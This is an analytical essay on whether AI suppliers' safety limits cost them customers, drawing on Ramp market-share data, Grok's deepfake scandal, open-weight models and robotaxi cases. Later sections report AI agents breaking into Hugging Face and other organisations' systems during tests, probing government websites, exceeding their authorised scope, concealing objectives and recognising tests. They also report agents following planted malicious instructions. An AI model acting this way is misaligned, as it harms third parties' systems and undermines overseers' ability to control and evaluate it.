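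Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 help security firms find flaws in software, but it still reroutes requests to develop attacks that exploit those flaws. It also enrolled the first life scientists in a programme that gives vetted users Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits, and planned to admit more. Anthropic kept the limits on the most dangerous tasks and reduced the inconvenience to many other users, which is consistent with the argument for concentrating safeguards.

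Anthropic changed the price, the classifiers and the data retention rule together, so a rise in total sales wouldn't show which change mattered. The company could estimate the effect of the retention rule from its own records by comparing customers who regained zero data retention with similar firms that never had it. Both groups got the price cut, so it wouldn't explain a difference between them. The estimate would probably be somewhat too high, because the customers who asked for the exception were the most eager to use the model.

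Anthropic's overall revenue is a much less precise measure of how customers responded. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, and the document discusses problems with Fable's data retention, according to the newsletter thezvi. The newsletter reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the second quarter. The figures in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) imply that revenue grew by about 145 percent in the second quarter.

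thezvi lists the retention rule as one possible reason for the slowdown, along with unpopular Opus models, a strong new model from OpenAI and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. The retention rule can't have been the main reason. To match its earlier growth rate, Anthropic would have needed third-quarter revenue of about $28 billion, or $11.5 billion more than it earned. Fable 5 accounted for about a ninth of spending on Anthropic's models in Ramp's sample, so even doubling its sales would have filled only a small part of the gap. And the company was hardly losing its large customers. By the end of September, more than 11,900 were paying at least $100,000 a year, compared with about 950 a year earlier.

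### The refusal of military uses

The dispute with the US military concerned a different kind of limit, a ban on certain uses of the model. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the government banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's products. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can stop defence contractors from using its products in military work.

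The department, which wanted the forbidden uses, clearly resisted the limit. By mid-June, according to Fortune, it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would never again depend on a single AI supplier. Up to a third of the work may therefore have stayed on Claude for more than three months after the ban. A department with classified systems and slow procurement takes longer to switch suppliers than a start-up does.

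The dispute was still a commercial risk in October. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's prospectus lists the Pentagon among the risks to its business.

The direct loss was small, because the federal government probably supplied less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Even at 1 percent, losing all of it would have cost about $47 million in the first quarter of 2026, out of $4.7 billion in revenue. The designation could have cost far more by frightening off defence contractors, some of which are large companies with thousands of engineers. Anthropic risked more than one contract by keeping its position, but it had much less to lose than a supplier that depended on government work.

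Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that the share of firms paying Anthropic then rose by more than 6 percentage points in March and another 3.8 in April, to 34.4 percent. OpenAI's share fell by 2.9 points in April to 32.3 percent, so Anthropic led for the first time.

The timing offers some support for the view that businesses rewarded Anthropic for its principles. Its share had nearly quadrupled in a year, so it must have been about 9 percent in April 2025 and about 24 percent in February 2026. The share was already rising by an average of roughly 1.5 points a month before the dispute, but it rose by about 5 points a month in the two months afterward.

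The rise in adoption may have had other causes. Demand for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was so strong that spring that the service suffered frequent outages, according to Mint. Forrester's *Anthropic Doubles Down On Agentic For The Enterprise* describes a single week in which Anthropic launched ready-made agents for particular business functions, relaxed some of its more cautious safeguards and refused to give way on the two military uses. The relaxed safeguards could explain the rise in adoption as easily as the refusal could.

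Another possible cause is publicity. A public fight with the government put Anthropic in the news, and some firms may have tried Claude because they had heard of it, whatever they thought of autonomous weapons. Trying it was also easy. Ramp found that 52 percent of the firms using Anthropic or OpenAI used both, and that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. Ramp lists companies' policy positions among the reasons customers have turned against either supplier, along with new products and changes in billing.

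Daily payment records could help separate these causes. If the refusal attracted customers, new subscriptions should have jumped within days of the dispute becoming public, including at firms with no programmers. If Claude Code caused the growth, it should have been concentrated in engineering teams and followed the tool's improvements. Publicity could also explain a jump in the first few days, so researchers would also have to ask new customers why they signed up.

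Even if the refusal attracted customers, that wouldn't show that businesses like limits on their own use of AI. A retailer has no plans to build autonomous weapons, so the refusal doesn't limit what it can do. It might take the refusal as a sign that Anthropic keeps its word under pressure, which is useful to know about a company that handles confidential data. But the retailer could still be angry if a classifier interrupted its own work.

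### Which limits customers resisted, tolerated or liked

Customers most clearly resisted Anthropic storing their data. Anthropic dropped that part of the rule within three months even though it considered the monitoring important, which is stronger evidence of resistance than any complaint on social media. Customers also resisted safeguards they couldn't see and classifiers that mistook ordinary work for an attack. All three limits interfered with customers' legitimate work.

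Customers seem to have tolerated monitoring by software. Banks helped design a system that scans their own employees' requests for signs of weapons development, and customers who regained zero data retention still had to accept the misuse classifiers. But they may have lacked alternatives. OpenAI was building similar monitoring, so a bank that wanted either company's best models couldn't avoid monitoring by switching between them.

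Customers may have liked the detection of stolen credentials and, less certainly, the refusal of military uses. One company quoted in Anthropic's announcement said the new safeguards let it use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it couldn't before. If that is common, the redesigned monitoring increases sales. However, Anthropic chose which statements to publish. It also doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and customers pay only their cloud company for the storage, so their enthusiasm doesn't show how much they would pay Anthropic for the protection.

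## Whether less restricted suppliers have taken the market

Companies that disliked Anthropic's limits in 2026 would have found similar monitoring at OpenAI, but they could buy Grok, which xAI had marketed as less restricted than its rivals, or use an open-weight model. If less restricted competitors take the market, Grok and open-weight models should have taken market share from Anthropic and OpenAI. Robotaxis are an older comparison, because some companies confined their cars to small areas for years while others tried to expand faster.

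### What Grok allowed

When xAI (now called SpaceXAI) launched Grok in 2023, it promised the chatbot would answer "spicy" questions that most other AI systems rejected. It also built Grok into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and ask it to undress the person. Grok did this to children as well as adults, as Vergnolle (2026) describes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

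Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced differ because each study counted something different. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41 percent, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, included men and children and estimated just over three million images, or 65 percent, of which 23,000 showed children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the group used an AI tool to classify a sample and didn't look at users' requests, so its total includes invented people as well as real ones. AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent of images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

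This was an external harm, because the people in the photos were neither buyers nor sellers. A limit on undressing strangers would have protected only them, and SpaceXAI had invested little in such protections. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. X had also filed three annual risk reports under EU law without mentioning Grok.

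### How governments responded

*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. The New York Times reports that governments in India, Malaysia and the United States also began inquiries. Some countries banned Grok and lifted the bans after the company added safety measures, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026).

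On January 9, xAI limited image editing to paying users. Engadget complained that this merely turned the problem into a premium feature. Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said the people shown hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

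Penalties have come much more slowly than investigations. By mid-October, Ofcom still hadn't decided whether X had broken the law. The EU was still investigating in December, when its ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators don't enforce the ones they have.

The threat of penalties may have been enough to make SpaceXAI restrict Grok. A gap in the law left Ofcom without the power to investigate how the standalone Grok app creates illegal images, but after talks with Ofcom, SpaceXAI blocked the app from making images of real people in revealing clothes. It later stopped people in the UK from making pornography with the app and from having sexually explicit conversations with its companion chatbots. These later limits apply only to UK users, which suggests the company was responding to the regulator rather than to its customers.

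British law allows a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Suppose a company with £3 billion in revenue earns an extra £30 million a year from an image tool with few limits. The largest possible fine is £300 million, so the tool loses money on average if the chance of that fine exceeds 10 percent a year. The tool stays profitable if regulators rarely reach a decision.

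### Who uses Grok

Consumers wanted some of what Grok allowed, since they requested millions of sexualised images within days. But most of them paid nothing for the images, so the number of requests is weak evidence of revenue. The less restricted product hasn't taken the consumer market. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, nearly ten times Grok's estimated number of monthly users.

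Among businesses, Grok has grown quickly from a small base. The table shows the share of American firms on Ramp that paid each supplier.

| | July 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 43.5% | 43.8% | 44.8% |
| **OpenAI** | 39.7% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| **SpaceXAI** | 4.0% | 4.1% | 6.3% |

SpaceXAI's rise of 0.94 percentage points in July was its fastest in a year, according to Ramp, and its rise in October was more than twice as large. By then about one in nine firms that paid for any AI were paying SpaceXAI. (Ramp's figures imply a dip to 3.5 percent in August, which may reflect a later revision rather than lost customers.)

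These firms don't seem to be leaving the more restricted suppliers. Anthropic gained 1.1 points in October and OpenAI held steady. The share of firms paying for any AI rose by only 1 point while SpaceXAI gained 2.2, so many of its new customers were probably already paying another supplier and kept doing so. They don't spend much on Grok yet; Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption* reports that it received 2.2 percent of spending on tokens.

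SpaceXAI also profits when Anthropic grows, because it is Anthropic's largest supplier of computing power. A less restricted company can therefore do well without taking customers from a more restricted one.

Less restricted AI has its most obvious appeal in the government market. By July 2025, the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In January 2026, the week Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the military would put Grok on its networks. The next month, the government banned Anthropic's products because the company wouldn't permit certain military uses.

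This sequence fits the rebuttal well, but politics could also explain it. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, has close ties to the Trump administration. Kharazian reports that because of those ties, investors lowered their valuation of the company after the Democrats' election victories in November, though he thinks the investors overreacted.

### Why Grok is growing

Kharazian attributes Grok's growth to a strong coding product, a popular agent called Grokbot and an immense advantage in computing power. He compares the first two to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which drove Anthropic's rise. He doesn't list looser restrictions as a cause.

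The timing also fits the product launches better. SpaceXAI's fastest growth came at least six months after the image scandal, and by then the company had tightened Grok's limits. The scandal evidently didn't keep businesses away for long, though Grok might have grown faster without it.

A retailer that uses AI to process invoices gains nothing from being allowed to make sexualised images. Looser limits would matter mainly to businesses in fields like security, where Fable 5's classifiers interrupted legitimate work. If customers switched to Grok because of those interruptions, its share should have risen most among security firms after Fable 5 launched in June. Grok's increase in July is consistent with this, but Anthropic gained slightly more that month, and Ramp hasn't published the industry figures needed to check.

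Politics may also have an effect in the opposite direction. Ramp thinks Anthropic gained popularity from its dispute with the Trump administration and expects SpaceXAI to get no such benefit. If some firms avoid Grok because of Musk's politics, its market share understates how much customers like the product.

### The safeguards on open-weight models

An open-weight model is harder to restrict than Grok, because users can remove its refusals and the developer can't monitor what it does on someone else's computers.

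The safeguards in some of these models are weak even before anyone alters them. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested American models and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, DeepSeek's models complied with most openly malicious requests, while the American models refused nearly all of them. The Center is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so it isn't neutral. Its tests also predate the current Chinese models.

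The Center also found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were much more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. A buyer has more reason to care about this, because a refund agent that follows a command hidden in a shopper's complaint costs the retailer money. The retailer can add its own spending cap, but a better-protected model would make that extra work less necessary.

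Open-weight models have improved quickly, and Ramp describes them as only a few months behind the best closed models. Chinese developers supplied the largest and most capable open-weight models in nearly every month of 2026 up to August, according to a Hugging Face count reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). One Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came close to the leading closed models at coding and agent tasks.

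### How many businesses use them

Ramp estimates the use of open-weight models from payments to model-serving platforms, which give customers access to hundreds of models through one account. In January 2026, 4.5 percent of the firms that paid for AI used these platforms. By August, the share was 6.4 percent, equivalent to 3.6 percent of all firms on Ramp.

Ramp warns that the true share is probably lower, because model-serving platforms also sell access to closed models. But the measure also leaves out some use. Companies that run a downloaded model on their own servers don't pay these platforms, and neither do law firms that buy a legal assistant built on a Chinese model. The legal technology company Harvey recently built such a product on Kimi K3, after previously relying on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

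The platforms' customers are unusually heavy users of AI. In June, their median spending was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the median AI-buying firm, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. About 93 percent of them also paid Anthropic, compared with roughly three-quarters of all AI-buying firms. Only 3.6 percent paid neither Anthropic nor OpenAI.

Ramp concludes that open models don't appear to be replacing Anthropic or OpenAI. That is true of customer numbers, but both companies could be losing work from customers who stay, which a count of paying firms can miss. For example, the media and software company Thomson Reuters has moved some document review from Claude to a model it built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Ramp also says that the most advanced AI users, whose spending OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly depend on for growth, are spending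 more on open models.

Ramp finds, however, that firms buying AI for the first time still choose the large American companies. A firm with no AI engineers may not know how to compare hundreds of models, and a familiar supplier with sensible defaults is easier to buy from.

### Price

Open-weight models are often so cheap that companies could switch to them for the price alone, regardless of restrictions. The Chinese company Z.ai charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for its GLM-5.3-Flash model. If four-fifths of a company's tokens are input, it pays an average of $0.22 per million. Fable 5 cost businesses about $10 per million and GPT-5.6 Sol about $5. A company that uses 10 billion tokens a year would pay roughly $2,200 for GLM-5.3-Flash, $100,000 for Fable 5 or $50,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

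The models differ in capability, so their prices aren't directly comparable, but the price gap is large enough to attract even buyers who have never had a request refused. Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer explained the company's new model in terms of cost, saying that companies don't need ever larger and more expensive models to get useful results.

Other cost-conscious firms mostly bought cheaper models from suppliers that still imposed limits, which is the best evidence that price matters more than freedom from limits. In August, the growth in tokens on Ramp came mainly from cheaper closed models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series. Ramp found that open and Chinese models weren't driving the trend.

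An open licence isn't enough to win American customers. The French company Mistral is known for its open-weight models, but Ramp finds that fewer than 1 percent of American firms pay it. Others may use its models for free, but that wouldn't shift much revenue from its rivals to Mistral.

### Custody of data

Other companies choose open models because they want to keep their data. Forlini describes executives who fear that AI companies will learn their methods and use them to build competing products. These executives increasingly talk about "sovereign AI", meaning owning or controlling the equipment, software and models they depend on.

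A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers decides who can read its prompts, how long to keep logs and what the model may do. No supplier can impose a 30-day retention rule, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or withdraw the model overnight. The bank can also keep the same version for years, so a supplier's update can't change how its agents behave.

The same model therefore comes with very few limits from its supplier and gives the customer a great deal of control. A bank might add more restrictions than Anthropic would, such as recording every action and blocking any payment a manager hasn't approved. If the bank switches from Claude to this system, Anthropic loses a customer to a less restricted model, even though the agent the bank now uses is more restricted. Counting the switch as evidence for the rebuttal would confuse the supplier's restrictions on the model with the bank's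 restrictions on the agent.

Ramp's measure is a poor guide to this kind of demand. A firm that uses an open model through a platform still sends its text to another company, so it is more likely to be motivated by price or choice than by custody. The firms most concerned about custody run models themselves, and Ramp doesn't count that use. Moonshot's proposed deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google could create a middle option, letting a company use Kimi K3 through a cloud supplier it already trusts. In August, the companies still hadn't settled terms including access to customers' data.

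Running its own model is expensive for a small company. If it needs two engineers at $250,000 each and saves $2 per million tokens, it has to process 250 billion tokens a year to break even, ignoring the cost of equipment. A retailer that processes 100,000 invoices a year at 10,000 tokens each uses only 1 billion, so it would spend $500,000 to save $2,000. A bank might still pay this if it otherwise wouldn't use AI on confidential documents at all.

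Rob Gregory, head of information security at the security adviser Optiv, told Forlini that companies that run their own models are "trading control for responsibility". They have to fix their own security flaws and may give up the best performance in fields such as coding and financial analysis. They also become responsible for misuse by their staff, which an AI company would otherwise monitor.

Anthropic's new storage system could show whether these customers' main concern was who holds the data. Since late November 2026, eligible companies have been able to store the data themselves while Anthropic's classifiers keep running. If companies that moved to open models for privacy reasons return to Claude, they objected to giving up the data rather than to the limits on misuse. If they don't return, the reason could be price, custom training or a dislike of the classifiers, and researchers would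 have to compare firms that differ in these respects to tell which.

### What technology chiefs say

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 technology chiefs at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. More than a third preferred closed models, and the preference was growing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. They cited closed models' faster improvement, a shortage of in-house AI staff and data security. Their trust in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had also grown over two years.

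This is weaker evidence against open models than it first appears. If slightly more than a third of respondents prefer closed models, nearly two-thirds prefer open ones or have no fixed preference. With 100 respondents, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. The results also came out in January 2026, before Kimi K3 and Anthropic's retention rule.

Andreessen Horowitz has a stake in the answer because it invests in OpenAI. But it could profit from either outcome, because it also backs Harvey, which has since built a product on an open-weight model.

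Technology chiefs gave data security as a reason to buy closed models, while Forlini's executives gave it as a reason to avoid them. They may have different dangers in mind. A company with a small security team may trust a large supplier to keep hackers out better than it could itself, but one with a strong team may worry more about what the supplier could learn from its data. Neither concern has much to do with what a model refuses to do.

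The survey also found that 81 percent of the companies used three or more families of models, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier. When one model's restrictions block a task, a company with several suppliers can send that task to another model and leave the rest of its work where it is. This makes it easy for a less restricted supplier to win particular tasks, but harder for it to win all of a company's business.

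### Why caution has paid in robotaxis

Robotaxi companies mainly restrict where their cars drive and in what conditions. A company might let a car drive itself only on mapped city streets and not in snow. Loosening these limits brings in more passengers but exposes the car to situations it may not handle well.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, expanded slowly. It began as a Google research project in 2009 and opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. By its own count, it gave 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 across six American metropolitan areas in February 2026.

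Waymo's safety record is good. Its researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles and estimated that its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The company has an interest in this result, and the estimate is imprecise because serious crashes are rare. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after cars illegally passed stopped school buses.

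Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded faster than Waymo. In August 2023, California let Cruise and Waymo run paid driverless services around the clock throughout San Francisco, and Cruise was already preparing to enter many other cities. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

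California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. The regulator called the cars unsafe and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Cruise is an imperfect example of an unrestricted competitor, since its cars also had fixed operating areas. Its lack of candour probably did as much damage as the crash, and General Motors also had other uses for the money. But the case shows that one visible accident can destroy a company's lead, whereas an AI company can often survive thousands of smaller failures that nobody traces to it.

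Tesla is a more revealing comparison because it sells driving software under two arrangements. Its driver-assistance system works on most American roads, but a human driver has to supervise it and is normally responsible for what the car does. When Tesla launched a robotaxi service in June 2025, it used a small fleet in part of Austin, carried only invited passengers, and put an employee in each car who could stop it. By early 2026, it had started removing these employees from some cars.

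Musk had long said that Tesla's cars would be able to drive themselves almost anywhere, but the company adopted tight limits when it became the operator. This fits the third position, in which a company restricts its product when it bears the cost of failure. Tesla can bear some of that cost even when it isn't the operator. In 2025, a Florida jury found it partly liable for a fatal crash involving an earlier driver-assistance system. Tesla also had technical reasons to start small, and by early 2026 its service hadn't driven enough to support a safety comparison with Waymo's.

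Even Waymo can't easily prove that it prevents deaths. The United States has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower. Regulators and passengers therefore judge robotaxis mostly by less serious crashes, which are common enough to count.

Caution is easier to reward on the road than in software, partly because, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, people can easily trace a crash to the car. A robotaxi company usually owns or operates the cars, so it can't easily pass the loss to a customer. American rules also require the company to report crashes. Most importantly, a state such as California can stop the company's business by suspending its permit.

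Regulators have no comparable power over most AI software. California took 22 days to suspend Cruise, while Ofcom had spent nine months investigating X without reaching a decision. SpaceXAI needed no permit to release Grok's image editor, and millions of people could use it at once. An AI model's mistakes may also reach the public through another company's product, which makes it harder to identify the model responsible.

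Licensing also makes robotaxis weaker evidence of what customers prefer. After October 2023, San Franciscans couldn't choose a Cruise car even if they wanted one. Waymo may have gained passengers because they trusted it more, but it also gained them because the regulator removed its main competitor.

### What would confirm the rebuttal

Less restricted suppliers haven't taken the market in any of these cases. Grok is growing alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, open-weight models are mostly taking over particular tasks at companies that still pay both labs, and Waymo outlasted Cruise, which moved faster. These results count against the claim that customers generally leave for the supplier with the fewest limits. They don't show that customers would pay extra for limits, because the products also differ in price and quality and because California ordered Cruise's driverless cars off the road.

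The rebuttal doesn't require many customers to leave. In the example of companies A and B, dropping the safeguard saved $20 million and cost $25 million in reputation, so it became profitable once more than $5 million, or 5 percent of the rival's $100 million in profit, moved to the less restricted company. A cheaper safeguard can remain worth keeping despite a much larger loss of customers. If it cost only $1 million, the shift would have to exceed $24 million, or 24 percent, before dropping it became profitable.

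Real companies' thresholds will differ, but the calculation shows the need to measure how much business moves between two models that match in capability, price and data terms and differ only in their supplier-imposed limits. If the less restricted model took a quarter of its rival's business within a year, even a cheap safeguard would be hard to sustain. A shift of 1 or 2 percent would worry only a supplier whose safeguards were expensive. Grok's 2.2 percent of token spending would fall below the lower threshold even if every dollar came from customers escaping Anthropic's limits.

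Prices could provide a second test. If businesses value freedom from supplier-imposed limits, they should pay more for a less restricted model of the same quality. Open-weight models currently compete by being much cheaper, so their prices show no such premium. A model-serving platform could offer one open model in two versions, with and without its refusals, and vary the prices among randomly chosen customers. If half the customers still chose the unrestricted version when it cost 10 percent more, that would be good evidence for the rebuttal. The platform would have to exclude dangerous uses from the trial and check that removing the refusals hadn't damaged the model, as happened in some of Yoon and colleagues' tests.

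Market shares can also fail to reflect competitive pressure if a restricted supplier loosens its limits before customers leave. Anthropic restored zero data retention for eligible customers within three months and made its cybersecurity classifiers less intrusive, so its stable share doesn't prove that the original limits didn't hurt its business. SpaceXAI, by contrast, tightened Grok's limits under pressure from regulators. To detect a race to loosen limits, researchers would have to track how each company's limits change after a rival gains customers, and separate the limits that protect buyers from those that protect everyone else.

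## Whether restraint still pays as systems become more capable

A retailer loses little when its AI supplier refuses to help with cyberattacks, since the retailer has no reason to ask for that help. The supplier gives up more revenue when it withholds something many customers would pay for, which happens more often as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI began selling a flagship model without its strongest cyber functions and shelved the next version the same month. Both decisions followed accidents involving OpenAI's own agents.

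### How capability changes the calculation

A more capable agent can take on bigger jobs without help, so its mistakes do more damage and control becomes more valuable. But bigger jobs are also worth more, so a buyer gives up more by accepting a limit, and a competing vendor that drops the limit has more to offer.

Suppose the retailer uses an agent to negotiate contracts with its suppliers. An unrestricted agent saves $400 per contract after the cost of checking. A restricted agent, which needs a manager to approve unusual terms, saves $300. A bad contract costs $40,000.

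| | Value of the unrestricted agent | Value of the restricted agent |
|---|---|---|
| **They fail on 1 contract in 200 and 1 in 2,000** | $200 | $280 |
| **They fail on 1 contract in 500 and 1 in 5,000** | $320 | $292 |
| **They fail as often as in the first row, but others bear half the loss** | $300 | $290 |

If the savings and the losses both grew tenfold, every value in the table would also grow tenfold, and the retailer would make the same choices. Higher stakes alone therefore don't favour more or less control. Control becomes more valuable if losses grow faster than benefits, and less valuable if failures become rarer or other people bear the losses.

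The same is true of the two companies deciding whether to keep a safeguard. By dropping its safeguard, Company A saved $20 million and took $30 million from its rival but lost $25 million through damage to its reputation, for a net gain of $25 million. If better models tripled both the business it took and the damage to its reputation, A would gain $35 million. If they tripled only the damage, A would lose $25 million.

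More capable models also make it harder for a supplier to prove that its safeguards work. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports a warning in Anthropic's draft prospectus that models may know when the company is testing them, which severely limits its ability to judge their safety. Nolan adds that Anthropic's models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". A buyer might want a safe model more but refuse to pay extra, because no supplier can show that its model is safe. This problem affects the buyer's own approval steps and spending caps less, because they limit the damage even when test results are misleading.

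### What OpenAI withheld from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI initially gave only trusted testers access to the strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The version sold to the public refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might misclassify legitimate work as misuse and slow, pause or stop it.

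The withheld functions are probably worth a lot to security firms, which could use them to find flaws in clients' software before criminals do. OpenAI can keep some of this value by vetting more firms and giving them access. But a firm that needs the functions before it has access has a reason to look for another supplier.

Public data don't show how much business OpenAI lost this way. Kharazian reports that Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra together made up 69.5 percent of spending in October, up from 67.7 percent, but he doesn't separate Astra from the others. The newsletter thezvi calls Astra impressive and says that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter. Astra was on sale for only the last four weeks of that quarter, so it can't explain much of the difference between the two companies.

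OpenAI's total revenue can't isolate the effect of the limits either. Suppose that each month the limits cost OpenAI $50 million in sales to security firms, while the new model earns an extra $400 million from other customers. Monthly revenue rises by $350 million, and an observer might conclude that the limits cost nothing.

OpenAI could measure the loss from withholding functions by comparing security firms it admitted as testers with similar firms it narrowly turned down. If spending rose by 30 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second, access to those functions would have added about 20 percentage points to spending growth among such firms.

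On the day OpenAI announced Astra's limits, Anthropic released models that interrupted customers less often. If limits drove most purchases, Anthropic should then have gained on OpenAI, but Ramp's data are mixed. In October, the share of firms paying Anthropic rose while OpenAI's stayed flat, but token spending grew faster at OpenAI. Ramp's weekly figures for nearly the same period show Anthropic's share of token spending rising sharply. None of these figures isolates the effect of limits, because both companies also changed their prices and Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 in late September.

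### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it at the end of September. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI continued to sell the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

OpenAI showed real restraint in holding the model back, but this wasn't clearly bad for business. It would have had a reason to do so even if it cared only about its customers, because a model that exceeds its authority is a poor product as well as a danger to the public. A retailer, for example, doesn't want an agent that pays invoices it was told to leave alone.

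During the delay, customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, or use GPT-6.1 Sol at about a fifth of the price per token. The delay would have cost OpenAI much more if it had had nothing else to sell.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, at most two months after the planned date for its shelved predecessor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also charges 20 percent less per token for it.

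The new model is at least as dangerous by OpenAI's own ratings. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it "critical" for cybersecurity and that it is the company's first public model rated "high" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI expanded its monitoring, tightened its filters, and put the model on general sale. The company was willing to delay a flagship for a month or two rather than sell a model that failed its tests, but this is weak evidence about what it would do if the repairs took two years and a rival was already selling something equivalent.

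### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their cyber skills. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

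OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models after further incidents, including one in which agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press (2026).

The pauses show that a leading company will stop valuable work when it loses control of its systems. However, they seem to have affected mainly models that OpenAI hadn't released. The company kept selling the models that earned its revenue, so the pauses cost it future sales, not current ones. They also protected OpenAI, because an agent that ignores its limits could damage its developer's systems as well as someone else's.

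### Whether buyers changed suppliers

Businesses didn't leave OpenAI after the break-in in any number that Ramp can detect, though some should have if businesses punish unsafe suppliers. The share of firms paying OpenAI rose slightly between July and September and held steady in October. The share paying any AI supplier rose in October, so firms didn't turn away from AI as a whole either.

Total AI spending on Ramp rose by only 1.65 percent that month. Kharazian attributes this to falling prices, weak growth outside a few industries and faltering spending by engineering teams, rather than to the incidents.

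A larger shift happened at Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to different AI models. Open-weight models processed more than half of its text in August, up from 13 percent in April, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Fear of rogue agents probably didn't cause the shift, because open-weight models tend to have weaker safeguards. They are also much cheaper. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform.

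Buyers may have had good reasons to stay with OpenAI. The attack hurt Hugging Face rather than OpenAI's customers, and it happened during a test that most customers would never run. Anthropic had also had accidents, so switching to it wouldn't have given a firm a supplier with a clean record.

Some firms may have kept the same supplier but limited their agents more tightly, which payment data wouldn't show. OpenAI could check its own records for this. If customers lowered spending caps and added approval steps more in the weeks after the news than in earlier months, the break-in increased demand for control without changing market share.

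### Websites that turn agents away

By the autumn, many companies were blocking AI agents, mostly those belonging to other people. Inc. Russia lists Amazon, Booking.com, eBay, Target and United Airlines among the companies that ban or restrict agents they haven't approved. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab block agents from customers' accounts, according to Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026). These companies are deciding which agents to let onto their websites, which is different from changing their own AI supplier.

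Some websites have clear safety reasons for blocking AI agents. JPMorgan's finance chief said some agents move money using shared passwords, which he called "not secure", according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. He also warned that customers who share their passwords could be responsible for what an agent does.

Others have commercial reasons. Yelp admits agents whose developers pay for its data. Amazon runs its own shopping agent and is suing the AI company Perplexity, which says Amazon wants people rather than software to see its advertisements. Perplexity has an interest in saying so, but advertising clearly matters to some sites. Since September 15, the internet company Cloudflare has by default blocked agents on new websites that use it, but only on pages that carry advertisements.

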